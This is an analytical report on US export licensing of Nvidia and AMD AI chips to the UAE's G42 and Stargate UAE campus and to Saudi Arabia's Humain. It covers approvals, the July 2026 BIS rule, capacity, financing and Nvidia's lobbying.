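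About a fifth of the chips would reportedly go to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centres in the UAE. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, called this a "guaranteed import quota". Neither government published such a guarantee, and BIS has not acted as if bound by one. It licensed set amounts for individual companies, and later dropped the limit for some of them.

Imports at the full rate would fill the 5 GW campus in five years, and G42's annual share of 100,000 chips would need another 200 MW each year. Deliveries have lagged behind the reported schedule, under which the UAE could have received half a million chips by the end of 2025. The Emirati ambassador announced the first delivery under the agreement in May 2026.

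### Stargate UAE and Nvidia's part in it

The first project on the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that G42 and its partners announced a week after Trump's visit. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) lists the partners as OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador to Washington, said the second half of the project is Emirati investment in digital infrastructure in the United States.

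G42 is building the cluster through its data-centre company, Khazna, and the partners planned for OpenAI and Oracle to operate it. Nvidia is to supply the chips, which Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, identifies as GB300s. Kress told investors that Blackwell could bring Nvidia $25 billion in sales per gigawatt. At that rate, the whole cluster would bring in about $25 billion and the first 200 MW about $5 billion.

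The usual price given for the project is therefore probably not its full cost. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, puts Stargate UAE at $30 billion. If $25 billion of that went to Nvidia's equipment, only $5 billion would remain for the land, buildings, power supply and cooling of a gigawatt site. The $30 billion may be an early estimate, or it may leave out chips that the American tenants will buy themselves.

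### From the first licence to the first delivery

The table follows the chips and the campus through each stage. Its power figures for chips assume 2 kW each.

| Stage | Date | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official plan for the campus | May 2025 | No number given | 5 GW |
| Import limit reported by the press | May 2025 | Up to 500,000 a year | 1 GW a year |
| First licences, for American operators | October 2025 | Not published | Not published |
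| Approval for G42 | 19 November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | 70 MW |
| First delivery | Announced 8 May 2026 | Not published | Not published |
| Finished buildings on the campus | 8 December 2026 | Not published | 200 MW |
| Confirmed in operation on the campus | 8 December 2026 | None | None |

BIS took about five months to issue the first licences under the framework. According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that Nvidia could ship to American companies with data centres in the UAE. None of the chips were for G42, which was supposed to be building the main project.

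Estimates of the value of these licences differ by a factor of about ten. Tom's Hardware put it at tens of billions of dollars and mentioned 500,000 GPUs in its headline, while *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*, from Middle East AI News, put it at several billion. The smaller figure is more believable. At $29,000 to $50,000 per chip, 500,000 GPUs would cost about $15 billion to $25 billion, so Tom's Hardware seems to have given the value of a full year's imports under the reported limit, although BIS had licensed only a first instalment. At those prices, several billion dollars would buy perhaps 100,000 chips, but this is a guess, and EnterpriseAM noted that the number and value were not public.

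Middle East AI News went too far in concluding that the licences removed any doubt that Stargate UAE would stay on schedule. EnterpriseAM understood the first batch to be for other American-linked data centres, and the company building Stargate UAE still had no licence of its own.

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department approved G42's purchase of up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) also treats this as a separate allowance for each of the two Gulf companies. Al Otaiba called the approval "another milestone", according to Business Recorder. But the allowance was only about a third of what G42 had reportedly expected for a single year, and would fill only 70 MW of the 200 MW that Stargate UAE was due to open in 2026. To fill the rest, G42 needed either a further approval or American tenants who brought their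 own chips.

Nearly six months later, on 8 May 2026, Al Otaiba told an audience in Washington that a first batch of advanced chips had arrived and that more would follow, as The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) reports. He did not say how many chips had arrived or which company had received them. The South China Morning Post identified the chips as Blackwell Ultra, the type of GPU in the GB300. Ata, in *Al Otaiba*, adds that the UAE expected the further deliveries in the following months.

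The country already had advanced Nvidia chips. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had accumulated more than 21,000 Nvidia GPUs there under licences from the Biden administration and was using them to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. "First" in Al Otaiba's announcement presumably means the first under the 2025 agreement, or perhaps the first for G42.

The number of chips that have arrived since then is not public. The embassy has updated its page on the partnership at least once since July 2026, but its information on deliveries still covers only the first batch and the promise of more.

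### 200 megawatts or 500

The same page, the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, gives a larger figure for the first phase, with "the first 500-megawatts coming online in 2026". Almost every other account gives 200 MW, including Al Otaiba's statement of May 2025. Reuters still used 200 MW in September 2026, as did EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* in late October.

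Khazna's announcement of 8 December 2026 confirms the 200 MW figure. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the company had finished two buildings, which will provide the site's first 200 MW of computing capacity, and was preparing to start the next phase. The embassy's 500 MW figure may include a later phase or other sites, or it may be a mistake.

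The 200 MW was not yet running either. Telecompaper adds that the facility was entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and network equipment before customers depend on it. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) captions a photograph "The first phase of the UAE–US AI Campus is now complete", which is true of the construction but could easily mislead readers into thinking the computers were already running.

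TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* reported in June that the first phase should be operational before the end of the year. Khazna could still open part of it by then, since operators often open a large data centre one hall at a time, but testing all 200 MW in the remaining three weeks would be very fast.

Khazna did not announce how many chips were installed, and the number could be far below the roughly 100,000 that the buildings can power. Nagraj also mentions a 100 MW data centre that Khazna was about to deliver in the emirate of Ajman. It is a separate project, so including it would also overstate the campus's capacity.

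### What the Iran war did to the plan

The other 4 GW may not be on the campus. In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April the Iranian armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that showed a map of its supposed location. According to The Straits Times, two people familiar with the project confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra, an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran had also targeted.

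By September Emirati officials were revising the whole project, six people told Reuters. Four of the six expected a network of data centres across the country instead of the single 10-square-mile campus. Officials were considering putting some facilities underground and placing those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains in the north and northeast. The redesign also included missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment and probably blast-resistant concrete.

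G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned, but that the details were under "continuous review". This can be consistent with the Reuters report, in which two sources expected the first phase to continue at the original site, with extra protection from air attack, and only the later phases to move. *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (Combs, 2026) reports that Ruth Berry of Nvidia gave a similar assurance in October. Nvidia's plan to sell chips to the UAE could stay the same even if the buildings were spread across six sites.

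Reuters' sources were anonymous, but they included an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives, and they agreed on the main point. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to being final or how it would affect the cost and timetable. For now it seems safest to treat 5 GW as a target for the country.

Splitting up the later phases would matter more for training very large models than for answering users' questions. A company training one such model wants its chips close together because they exchange data constantly. Answering questions from users in Cairo and Mumbai can be spread over several sites quite easily, and a company may prefer this because one attack then cannot stop the whole service. The regional cloud business that the Commerce Department described in May 2025 is mostly this kind of work.

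### The rule of July 2026

Until 10 July 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any buyer in the UAE. BIS changed this with a rule issued that day and effective immediately. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, linked the change to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. Critics have pointed to MGX's financial links.

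The UAE's move into Country Group A:5 received more attention than any other change. It matters a good deal for many goods because it opens up a licence exception, Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers military items, some commercial satellites, and equipment for oil production, desalination and nuclear power. Only approved recipients in the UAE can use the exception.

For AI chips the list of approved entities matters more than the new group. The Federal Register notice treats the possible recipients as follows.

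| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | STA for other sensitive goods |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes |
| MGX | Licence, with favourable review | No |
| Any other company | Licence, unless BIS adds it to the list | No, unless BIS adds it to the list |

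An exporter has to check the ultimate consignee and all the end users against this list, and needs a licence unless every one of them is on it. Nvidia could therefore send racks to Microsoft's Emirati subsidiary for Microsoft's own use without applying to BIS for a licence. If Core42 took delivery of the same racks so that an unlisted bank in Dubai could install and use them, the exporter would need a licence, because the bank would be an end user. The same test applies to transfers within the UAE, so G42 could pass a rack to Oracle without a licence, but not to an unlisted company.

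BIS's exemption for government agencies excludes their contractors and grantees. It also excludes state-owned corporations, a significant limit in a country where the state owns much of the economy. The defence ministry, for example, can receive AI chips without a licence, but ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, cannot unless BIS approves it separately. Listed entities remain subject to other American controls, such as those on exports for certain weapons programmes.

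BIS put no limit on quantity. In November 2025 G42 had permission for 35,000 GB300 equivalents, and from 10 July 2026 it could import any number without using that licence. In practice, its imports were then limited by money, finished buildings and Nvidia's supply of chips. The lack of a cap is a much larger concession than the move to A:5, and it went further than the 100,000 chips a year that the press had reported for G42 in 2025, at least until the approval runs out.

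The list covers G42, OpenAI and Oracle, the Stargate UAE partners likely to take delivery of chips. Cisco, SoftBank and Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, are not on it. Anthropic can still reach Emirati customers through Microsoft's machines, as it was already doing in 2025.

### How other companies can get on the list

A company that wants to join the list sends BIS a request for an advisory opinion, a formal answer on how the export rules apply to a particular case. It can ask for licence-free chips, for STA or for both. The secretary of commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS must inform the company within another five days and, if the secretary approves the request, begin adding the company to the list.

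The government has 30 days to decide, and its silence does not count as approval. For STA, BIS promised to consider US security and foreign policy interests case by case, including the company's ability to comply with the rules and its past compliance. It did not publish a separate standard for chips.

BIS gave the departments of Defense and Energy no formal role in deciding who joins the list, although they have one in ordinary licensing. Their officials might still be consulted through the White House, but they would give an opinion on each company only once, whereas under the old system they could review each large shipment.

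BIS expected the whole rule to save exporters about 50 licence applications a year and $950 in paperwork. But G42's approval of November 2025 covered perhaps $1 billion of chips, so removing even a few applications can free a large amount of trade from case-by-case review.

MGX is not on the list, so exporters still need a licence to supply it with chips, but BIS announced that it "intends to favorably review" applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers bound for the UAE. Officials can still refuse an application or attach conditions, which they cannot do in advance when G42 imports chips without a licence. Since MGX mainly owns stakes in other companies, favourable review may be most useful for data centres it has invested in.

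### G42's deadline

The approval for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS said that if the two had not "become U.S. companies" by then, they would have to apply for approval through the same 30-day procedure as other applicants. Approvals for the American companies on the list do not expire.

BIS did not define "US company". The term might mean a company headquartered in the United States, which is how the rule describes Microsoft and the other seven, or one with American owners. A minority stake is evidently not enough, because G42 already had two American investors, Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, when BIS classed it as a UAE company.

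G42 began to look for a solution soon after the rule came out. On 15 July the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company was considering selling some of its shares to American investors (البيان, *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين*, 2026). In early September the Chinese news service Jiemian reported that G42 was in preliminary talks to raise billions of dollars, with the amount and form not yet settled (界面, *阿布扎比AI企业G42据悉考虑融资数十亿美元*, 2026). Jiemian also listed Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, among the existing investors.

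A day later, Bloomberg reported that G42 was in exploratory talks about bringing in American companies as majority owners. 东方财富网's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026) adds that G42 was considering setting up a new entity in the United States and had not made a final decision. No sale had been made public by early December.

Selling a majority would transfer control of the company that leads the UAE's national AI programme from Sheikh Tahnoon to American shareholders. Creating a new American entity might satisfy a test based on headquarters while leaving the same people in charge. Whether the US government would accept that depends on a definition it has not published, but it would have little reason to if it wanted real American control.

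G42 does not have to sell anything to keep buying chips. It can apply to stay on the list, or its suppliers can go back to applying for ordinary licences, as they did in 2025. BIS could also extend the date. But American officials would decide in each case, and a company planning a gigawatt of data centres would understandably want a more dependable arrangement. The deadline also gives G42 a reason to import as many chips as it can before April, within the limits set by its 200 MW of new buildings and by chip supply, which Nvidia expects to stay short.

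Stargate UAE is less exposed to the deadline than G42 itself. OpenAI and Oracle could keep importing chips for the cluster after April 2027, provided they or their subsidiaries took delivery and were the only end users. But if G42 owns the machines and leases them to its American partners, it would be the ultimate consignee, and new shipments would need a licence again once its approval lapsed.

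## The Saudi agreement with Humain

Exporters still need a licence from BIS for every advanced chip they send to Saudi Arabia, whereas G42 can import Nvidia's best chips without one at least until April 2027. Humain's only publicly known approval covers up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents. Its plans have grown from several hundred thousand Nvidia GPUs to as many as 600,000, but it has specified a product and phase for only about 45,000 of them.

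### The announcement in Riyadh

On 13 May 2025, while Trump was in Riyadh, Nvidia announced that Humain would build AI factories "with a projected capacity of up to 500 megawatts". Humain would fill them with several hundred thousand of Nvidia's most advanced GPUs over five years. The first phase would be a supercomputer with 18,000 GB300 chips, linked by InfiniBand, Nvidia's networking system for large clusters.

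The first phase consists of 250 racks, which would draw about 36 MW at 2 kW per GPU, or 7 per cent of the planned 500 MW. At Kress's rate of $25 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia would receive about $900 million from the first phase and $12.5 billion from the full 500 MW.

The 18,000 chips were the closest thing to a firm order, because Nvidia named a product and a quantity and wrote that the first phase "will be" this machine. It described the rest as "projected" and "up to", which commits Humain to very little. Even the first phase depended on an export licence that BIS did not approve for another six months. The 18,000 chips seem best read as an intended first purchase, and the 500 MW as a target.

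Nvidia said the data centres would be a foundation for "training and deploying sovereign AI models at scale" and would serve industries in Saudi Arabia and abroad. Humain also agreed to adopt Omniverse, Nvidia's software for simulating factories and robots.

### 600,000 planned and 35,000 licensed

The US and Saudi governments signed a memorandum called the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership on 18 November 2025, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's first visit to the United States since 2018. The White House said the memorandum would give the kingdom access to leading American AI systems while protecting American technology from foreign influence. It did not replace export licensing, so Nvidia still needed BIS's permission to ship chips to the kingdom.

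The next day, at an investment forum in Washington, Humain (2025) announced plans to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs over three years. At 2 kW each, they would need about 1.2 GW, more than twice the power in the May plan, which covered five years. Part of the increase came from expanding abroad. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* reports that the May plan covered only Saudi Arabia and that the new one added sites in the United States. Humain was to develop those with Global AI, an American data-centre company.

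The plan is harder to compare with the licence because it includes American sites, where chips need no export licence. Humain did not announce how it would divide the 600,000 chips between the two countries. If half went to America, the Saudi half would still be almost nine times the licensed amount. The often-quoted gap between 600,000 and 35,000 is therefore the largest the shortfall could be.

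Humain also announced two large projects in Saudi Arabia with American companies. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would install and run up to 150,000 Nvidia GPUs in an "AI Zone" in Riyadh. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would build a network of data centres with Humain, starting with a site of more than 500 MW. This would be xAI's first large deployment outside the United States.

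Adding these projects to the 600,000 would be a mistake because Humain may well have already included them in that figure, although its announcement does not make this clear. At 2 kW per GPU, the xAI site could hold about 250,000 chips. Together with the AWS chips, that would make 400,000, or two-thirds of Humain's total.

The November announcement included at least one cluster that Nvidia had already announced in May, the first phase of about 18,000 GB300s. Humain named xAI as its partner in launching it, which gave the first phase a major user but added no chips. The cluster's intended use also changed. In May Nvidia had emphasised sovereign models, but by November Humain expected the cluster to help train future versions of Grok and answer Grok users' questions.

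A few hours after the forum, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents each for Humain and G42, as Pietsch reported. Humain's allowance was almost twice what the first cluster required, but less than a quarter of what AWS alone planned to install in Riyadh. To exceed that limit, AWS and xAI would need either a larger approval for Humain or licences that named them.

### The first shipment and the October 2026 plan

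Humain received its first Nvidia chips about six weeks after the approval. Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025) reports that Tareq Amin, the company's chief executive, announced the delivery on LinkedIn on 29 December, more than four months before the Emirati ambassador announced the UAE's first batch. Amin did not say how many chips had arrived or which model they were, but he wanted everything running "before the start of the new year". Engineers could perhaps install a few racks in the three days that remained, but not a cluster of 18,000 chips, so either the first shipment was probably small or Amin was very optimistic.

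In October 2026 Humain announced a more detailed plan with Nvidia for about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 MW of AI capacity. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives the breakdown that The National had obtained.

| Part of the plan | Power | GPUs | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra servers (HGX B300) | 14 MW | About 6,000 | Installation from the fourth quarter of 2026 |
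| Vera Rubin, for an unnamed US customer | 50 MW | About 15,000 | June 2027 |
| Vera Rubin, for Humain's own cloud | 20 MW | About 6,000 | July or August 2027 |

The National gave only a combined figure of 21,000 for the Vera Rubin GPUs, so the table divides them in proportion to power. The plan allows 2.3 kW for each Blackwell GPU and 3.3 kW for each Vera Rubin GPU. The rule of 2 kW per chip is a little low for Blackwell, as expected, and much too low for Vera Rubin. A data centre built for 100,000 Blackwell GPUs could power only about 70,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, though each would do more computation.

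The plan is more specific than the 2025 announcements, but it is not yet an order. Both Vera Rubin projects depended on final agreements, and Humain did not publish a contract value or financing terms. It also did not make clear whether the 84 MW counted towards its earlier targets. If it does, and if the 18,000 GB300s are separate, the total would be 45,000 GPUs and about 120 MW. That is roughly a quarter of the 500 MW announced in May 2025, and Humain would reach it in August 2027 at the earliest, almost halfway through the five-year period. Data-centre programmes usually speed up after their first sites, so Humain may still meet the original target.

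The plan for 600,000 GPUs looks much less realistic. The three-year period ends in November 2028, and 45,000 GPUs would be 7.5 per cent of the total. AWS, xAI and the American sites would have to supply nearly all the rest, most of it in little more than a year.

Construction also limits what Humain can install. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (16 October 2026) reported that the company was inviting bids to design and build a 100 MW facility in Riyadh, with an option to double it. The contractor would be unlikely to finish it by June 2027, so the October plan presumably relies on other buildings.

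### Announced, licensed, delivered and running

The table shows how much of the Saudi programme was public at each date. It leaves out the separate AWS and xAI figures because of possible overlap.

| Date | Announced | Licensed | Delivered | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2025 | 18,000 GB300s (36 MW), then up to 500 MW over five years | None announced | None announced | None announced |
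| 19 November 2025 | Up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs over three years (1.2 GW), some of them in the US | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents (70 MW) | None announced | None announced |
| 29 December 2025 | No change | No change | First Nvidia shipment; no figure public | No figure public |
| 31 August 2026 | Up to 250 MW of AMD systems from 2027, and up to 1 GW by 2030 | No figure public for AMD | First AMD systems; no figure public | AMD systems in use; no figure public |
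| 22 October 2026 | About 27,000 Nvidia GPUs (84 MW) by August 2027 | No increase public | No total public | No total public |
| 8 November 2026 | Loans for about 25 MW of GPUs and a grid connection of up to 1 GW | No increase public | No total public | No total public |

The last two columns contain no amounts. Nvidia chips have arrived and AMD systems are serving customers, but outsiders can't tell whether Humain is running a few megawatts or several tens of megawatts.

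### Who buys the computing power

Humain aims to supply 6 per cent of the world's AI computing power by 2034, which according to Fortune (2025) would make it the third-largest provider after the United States and China. Saudi Arabia, with about 35 million people, could not use that much, so Humain would have to export most of it.

Humain can lease space and power to a company that operates its own chips, which seems to be the arrangement with AWS, or it can buy chips itself and rent them out through Humain Cloud. It also sells finished products. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists an Arabic language model called Allam, the chatbot Humain Chat, a line of computers called Horizon and a product for businesses called Humain One.

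The finished products fit Nvidia's sovereign AI pitch best because they give Arabic speakers an assistant in their own language. Humain planned to train the chatbot with Nvidia's open Nemotron models. But even a chatbot with a large Arabic-speaking audience needs far less than a gigawatt, and most of the capacity that has a known customer is for foreign companies.

The October plan allocates 50 of the 84 MW, or 60 per cent, to the unnamed US customer. This could be a company that already works with Humain, such as AWS or xAI, but this is a guess. Only the 20 MW for Humain Cloud was explicitly for Humain's own service, which can also have customers abroad.

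TradeArabia's *HUMAIN, DataVolt to develop 100MW of NEOM AI Data Center* reports that Humain and DataVolt, a data-centre developer, will build the first 100 MW of a 360 MW site at Oxagon, an industrial city in the NEOM development on the Red Sea coast. In October 2026 the two companies signed a preliminary agreement with Nebius, the Dutch neocloud that Nvidia has supported. Nebius would take up to 50 MW, half of the first stage, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. Nebius's customers could therefore be the final users of some of the chips at Oxagon.

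A large foreign tenant helps Humain borrow the large sums it needs, because banks prefer to lend against a long contract with one reliable company rather than contracts with many small Saudi customers. However, a few tenants could determine how quickly Humain grows, since one customer accounts for more than half of its best-defined plan.

### Paying for it

Humain aims to have 3 GW of data centres by 2030, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). This would cost about $180 billion at Huang's estimate of $60 billion per gigawatt, and the financing announced so far is a tiny fraction of that.

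In January 2026, Humain and the National Infrastructure Fund, a Saudi state lender known as Infra, agreed on a non-binding framework for up to $1.2 billion in financing to develop 250 MW of capacity. Huang's estimate would put the cost of that capacity at $15 billion, so the framework would cover at most 8 per cent of it. On 8 November the two signed the first loans under the framework, worth up to $667 million.

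According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), Humain will use one loan, of up to $293 million, for GPUs that need about 25 MW. It will use the other, of up to $373 million, for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could eventually serve 1 GW of computing equipment.

The first loan probably won't pay for all 25 MW of chips. At Kress's rates, Nvidia would charge about $625 million for that much Blackwell equipment and $1 billion for Vera Rubin. Humain may have to pay the difference from its own funds, as borrowers usually do, or it may be buying cheaper chips. Neither account identifies the manufacturer, so this may not be another Nvidia order.

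A substation takes years to build and lasts for decades, while chips lose value as soon as a new generation appears. A sensible developer would therefore build a large grid connection early and buy the chips in batches, whichever it expected to be scarcer. Nexithon Technologies reads the larger loan as a bet that grid connections will become scarcer than chips, which is possible, but the difference in lifespans is a more ordinary explanation. The 25 MW figure is therefore a better guide to what Humain is about to install than the 1 GW figure, which indicates what it hopes to build.

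Saudi Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, recently acquired 49 per cent of Humain, and the Public Investment Fund kept 51 per cent. Arab News puts the contributions for future investment at 9.9 billion riyals, or about $2.6 billion. That is roughly four times the November loans, but by Huang's estimate it would pay for only about 44 MW.

These sums are easier to reconcile with a 3 GW target if tenants bring their own chips, which are the largest part of the cost. MEED estimated the contract for the Riyadh building at $1 billion for 100 MW, or $10 billion per gigawatt, while Kress put Nvidia's equipment at $25 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt. A company that provides only the buildings and power can therefore announce far more capacity than it could afford to equip with chips.

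Humain could raise more money by selling shares to the public. Arab News reported in September 2026 that the company was preparing for a stock-market listing but had not announced a definite date or size. A listing would probably also require Humain to publish accounts, which might reveal how many chips it owns.

### AMD and the limits of Nvidia's hold

Humain had more than one supplier from the start. In May 2025, AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, announced a $10 billion collaboration with Humain. The companies planned up to 500 MW over five years, the same as in Nvidia's deal.

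AMD also set a nearer goal of "multi-exaflop capacity by 2026", which it could have met with a handful of racks. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, and a single rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs can exceed that at the low precision used for AI.

On 31 August 2026, Cisco (2026) announced that systems with AMD's MI355X GPUs were live in Saudi Arabia and serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". Cisco supplied the network that connects them. Humain rents the machines out for training and running models (李, *AMD、思科联手沙特HUMAIN*). The three companies plan to add up to 250 MW of capacity using AMD's newer MI400 chips, and expect it to start opening in the second half of 2027. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) gives their joint venture's long-term target as up to 1 GW by 2030.

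If the companies met every target, AMD systems would make up a third of Humain's 3 GW. AMD and Humain's next phase is about three times the size of Humain's October plan with Nvidia. Both figures are maximums, and AMD's may be less reliable because Humain's plan with Nvidia already assigns most of its capacity to a customer.

Humain also had other suppliers. Amin said the first Nvidia delivery followed a successful 2024 deployment of chips from Groq, an American company that designs processors for running AI models (Ismail, 2025, *HUMAIN receives first shipment of NVIDIA AI GPUs*). Humain did not exist in 2024, so it presumably took over the system from another Saudi organisation. Qualcomm, best known for phone chips, is also a partner.

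Humain's use of AMD as a second supplier is good evidence that a sovereign AI programme doesn't have to rely on Nvidia alone. A rich national buyer can have a second supplier without designing a chip. This doesn't contradict Huang's claim that custom chips are almost absent from this market, because AMD sells its GPUs to anyone.

Humain's tenants depend on Nvidia more than Humain itself does. AWS and xAI planned to use Nvidia GPUs in Saudi Arabia, and the US customer in the October plan is to get Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. A tenant that has written its software for Nvidia's CUDA will usually want the same chips in Riyadh as at home, and Humain has to provide them or lose the contract. AMD has a better chance with Humain's own cloud, where customers can choose by price and AMD offers ROCm, its open-source alternative to CUDA.

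A second supplier gives Humain some bargaining power over price and delivery, but not over US export policy. AMD is also an American company, and its advanced GPUs need export licences for Saudi Arabia too. Because Commerce approved the "equivalent" of 35,000 GB300s, it may count AMD chips towards that limit, in which case every AMD system Humain imports would reduce the amount of Nvidia equipment it could import. The amount of AMD equipment that BIS has licensed is not public.

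### Saudi Arabia's licensing status

The Bureau of Industry and Security's July 2026 rule upgraded only the UAE. Saudi Arabia remained in Country Group D:4, and the law firm Latham & Watkins noted that exports of AI chips to countries in that group still needed a licence. Saudi Arabia also has no equivalent of the Emirati list of approved entities, which is one reason the contrast between the two countries matters in the debate over US policy.

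The next major change, the rule of 19 November 2026, restored the written licence requirement for D:4 countries, and BIS's official summary contains no exemption or upgrade for Saudi Arabia. The rule's remote access controls also mean that Humain has to be careful about accepting Chinese customers.

American companies also face stricter licensing rules in Saudi Arabia than in some countries that BIS regards as unusually risky. According to Morrison Foerster, the new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries does not apply to chips for US-headquartered companies if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS announced no such exclusion for the D:4 country group, which includes Saudi Arabia. AWS could therefore receive Nvidia racks for its own use in Malaysia without a licence, but would need one in Riyadh.

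The October plan could soon exceed the licence limit. In November 2026, Hancock still gave the authorised amount as 35,000 GB300s. If Humain has used 18,000 of these for the first cluster and uses another 6,000 for the Blackwell part of the new plan, it will have 11,000 left, too few for the 21,000 Vera Rubin GPUs even if Commerce counted each as only one GB300.

Humain could fit the whole October plan within the limit only if the first cluster did not count and each Vera Rubin GPU was equivalent to less than about 1.4 GB300s. This is unlikely because Nvidia claims a large advance for the new generation. Humain's own 6,000 Vera Rubin GPUs might fit if the US customer obtained a separate licence for the other 15,000.

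Hancock reports that Gulf governments are concerned the upheaval at Nvidia could make Washington more reluctant to approve further exports. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told her that the deals with Humain and G42 rested on agreements between governments and would survive a change of chief executive. He is probably right about the existing approvals, but those agreements do not oblige BIS to grant the next one. The US customer's 50 MW is due in June 2027. Unless BIS has already approved the chips for it without an announcement, the exporter needs a new licence within about six months, which is roughly how long Humain's first approval took.

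## How far Nvidia's selling shaped US policy

In January 2025 the US government was preparing to cap how many advanced chips the Gulf states could buy. Four months later its officials were helping to announce sales to them, and by July 2026 G42 could import chips without a limit on quantity. Nvidia had wanted looser rules all along, as had the Gulf governments, several American technology companies and officials who worried about losing customers to China. The sheikh who led the Emirati side of the talks had also invested in a company belonging to President Trump's family.

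Nvidia and its allies probably did much to persuade Washington that chip exports were in the national interest. They probably had much less influence on which buyers got licences and when, which bargaining between governments explains better. Journalists have documented the private financial ties in detail but have not shown that those ties changed a decision.

### Huang at the announcements

Huang attended most of the public ceremonies. On 13 May 2025 he announced the Humain deal on stage at an investment forum in Riyadh during Trump's visit, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD and Amazon to cash in on Saudi Arabia's AI hub* (2025). Two days later in Abu Dhabi, he stood with Trump and the Emirati president while Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the head of Mubadala signed the campus agreement. A photograph of the signing appears in the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration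 Leaps Forward*.

Huang was present again in November 2025, when a small group of technology executives met the Saudi crown prince during his White House visit. On 19 November, Huang also joined Trump, the crown prince and Elon Musk at the investment forum in Washington. Hancock notes that the Commerce Department approved the chips for G42 and Humain hours later.

This is good evidence that Nvidia had access, but weak evidence that it influenced policy. A president announcing chip sales will want the seller present, whoever had the idea. Mezha's *US suspends UAE deal to purchase NVIDIA chips*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, goes a little further by mentioning Huang's personal involvement in the UAE negotiations, but it does not describe what he asked for or changed.

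Huang's clearest success in persuading Trump was over chip sales to China. In July 2025, after Huang met Trump at the White House, the administration lifted its restrictions on selling China the H20, a weaker chip. Fortune (2025), citing the New York Times, reports that Huang had lobbied for months, testifying to Congress and working closely with David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks sat nearby in the Oval Office while Huang made his case, and within an hour Trump said Nvidia could sell the chips to China again. But the government also had another reason to agree, because Lutnick linked the approval to trade talks in which China had promised to supply rare earth magnets.

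No comparable account of a meeting about the Gulf is public, but the H20 episode still seems to deserve some weight. If Huang could persuade Trump on sales to China, where the security objections are far stronger, he could plausibly have persuaded him on sales to an American partner.

### Running the world on American technology

Huang told foreign governments, including those in the Gulf, that they should own their AI, but his argument to Washington was that everyone should build AI with American products. "The American tech stack should be the global standard," he said on a podcast in July 2025, comparing it to the dollar. The stack includes everything from chips and networks to models and applications.

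The reasoning depends on how hard it is for developers to move their programs to another maker's chips. A country that cannot buy from Nvidia may buy from Huawei instead, train its engineers on Huawei's software and give Huawei revenue to improve its chips. On this view, an export restriction protects American technology for a while but then creates a stronger competitor.

White House officials made almost the same case as Nvidia. Sacks complained that the Biden administration had treated "diffusion" as a dirty word when diffusion is how technology companies win, MeriTalk reported, and he wanted the government to care about market share as well as security. At an event in Pittsburgh, he said the United States would have won if American companies had 80 per cent of the market in five years, but would have made a serious mistake if Huawei did, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House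 AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. His colleague Sriram Krishnan told an audience that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025).

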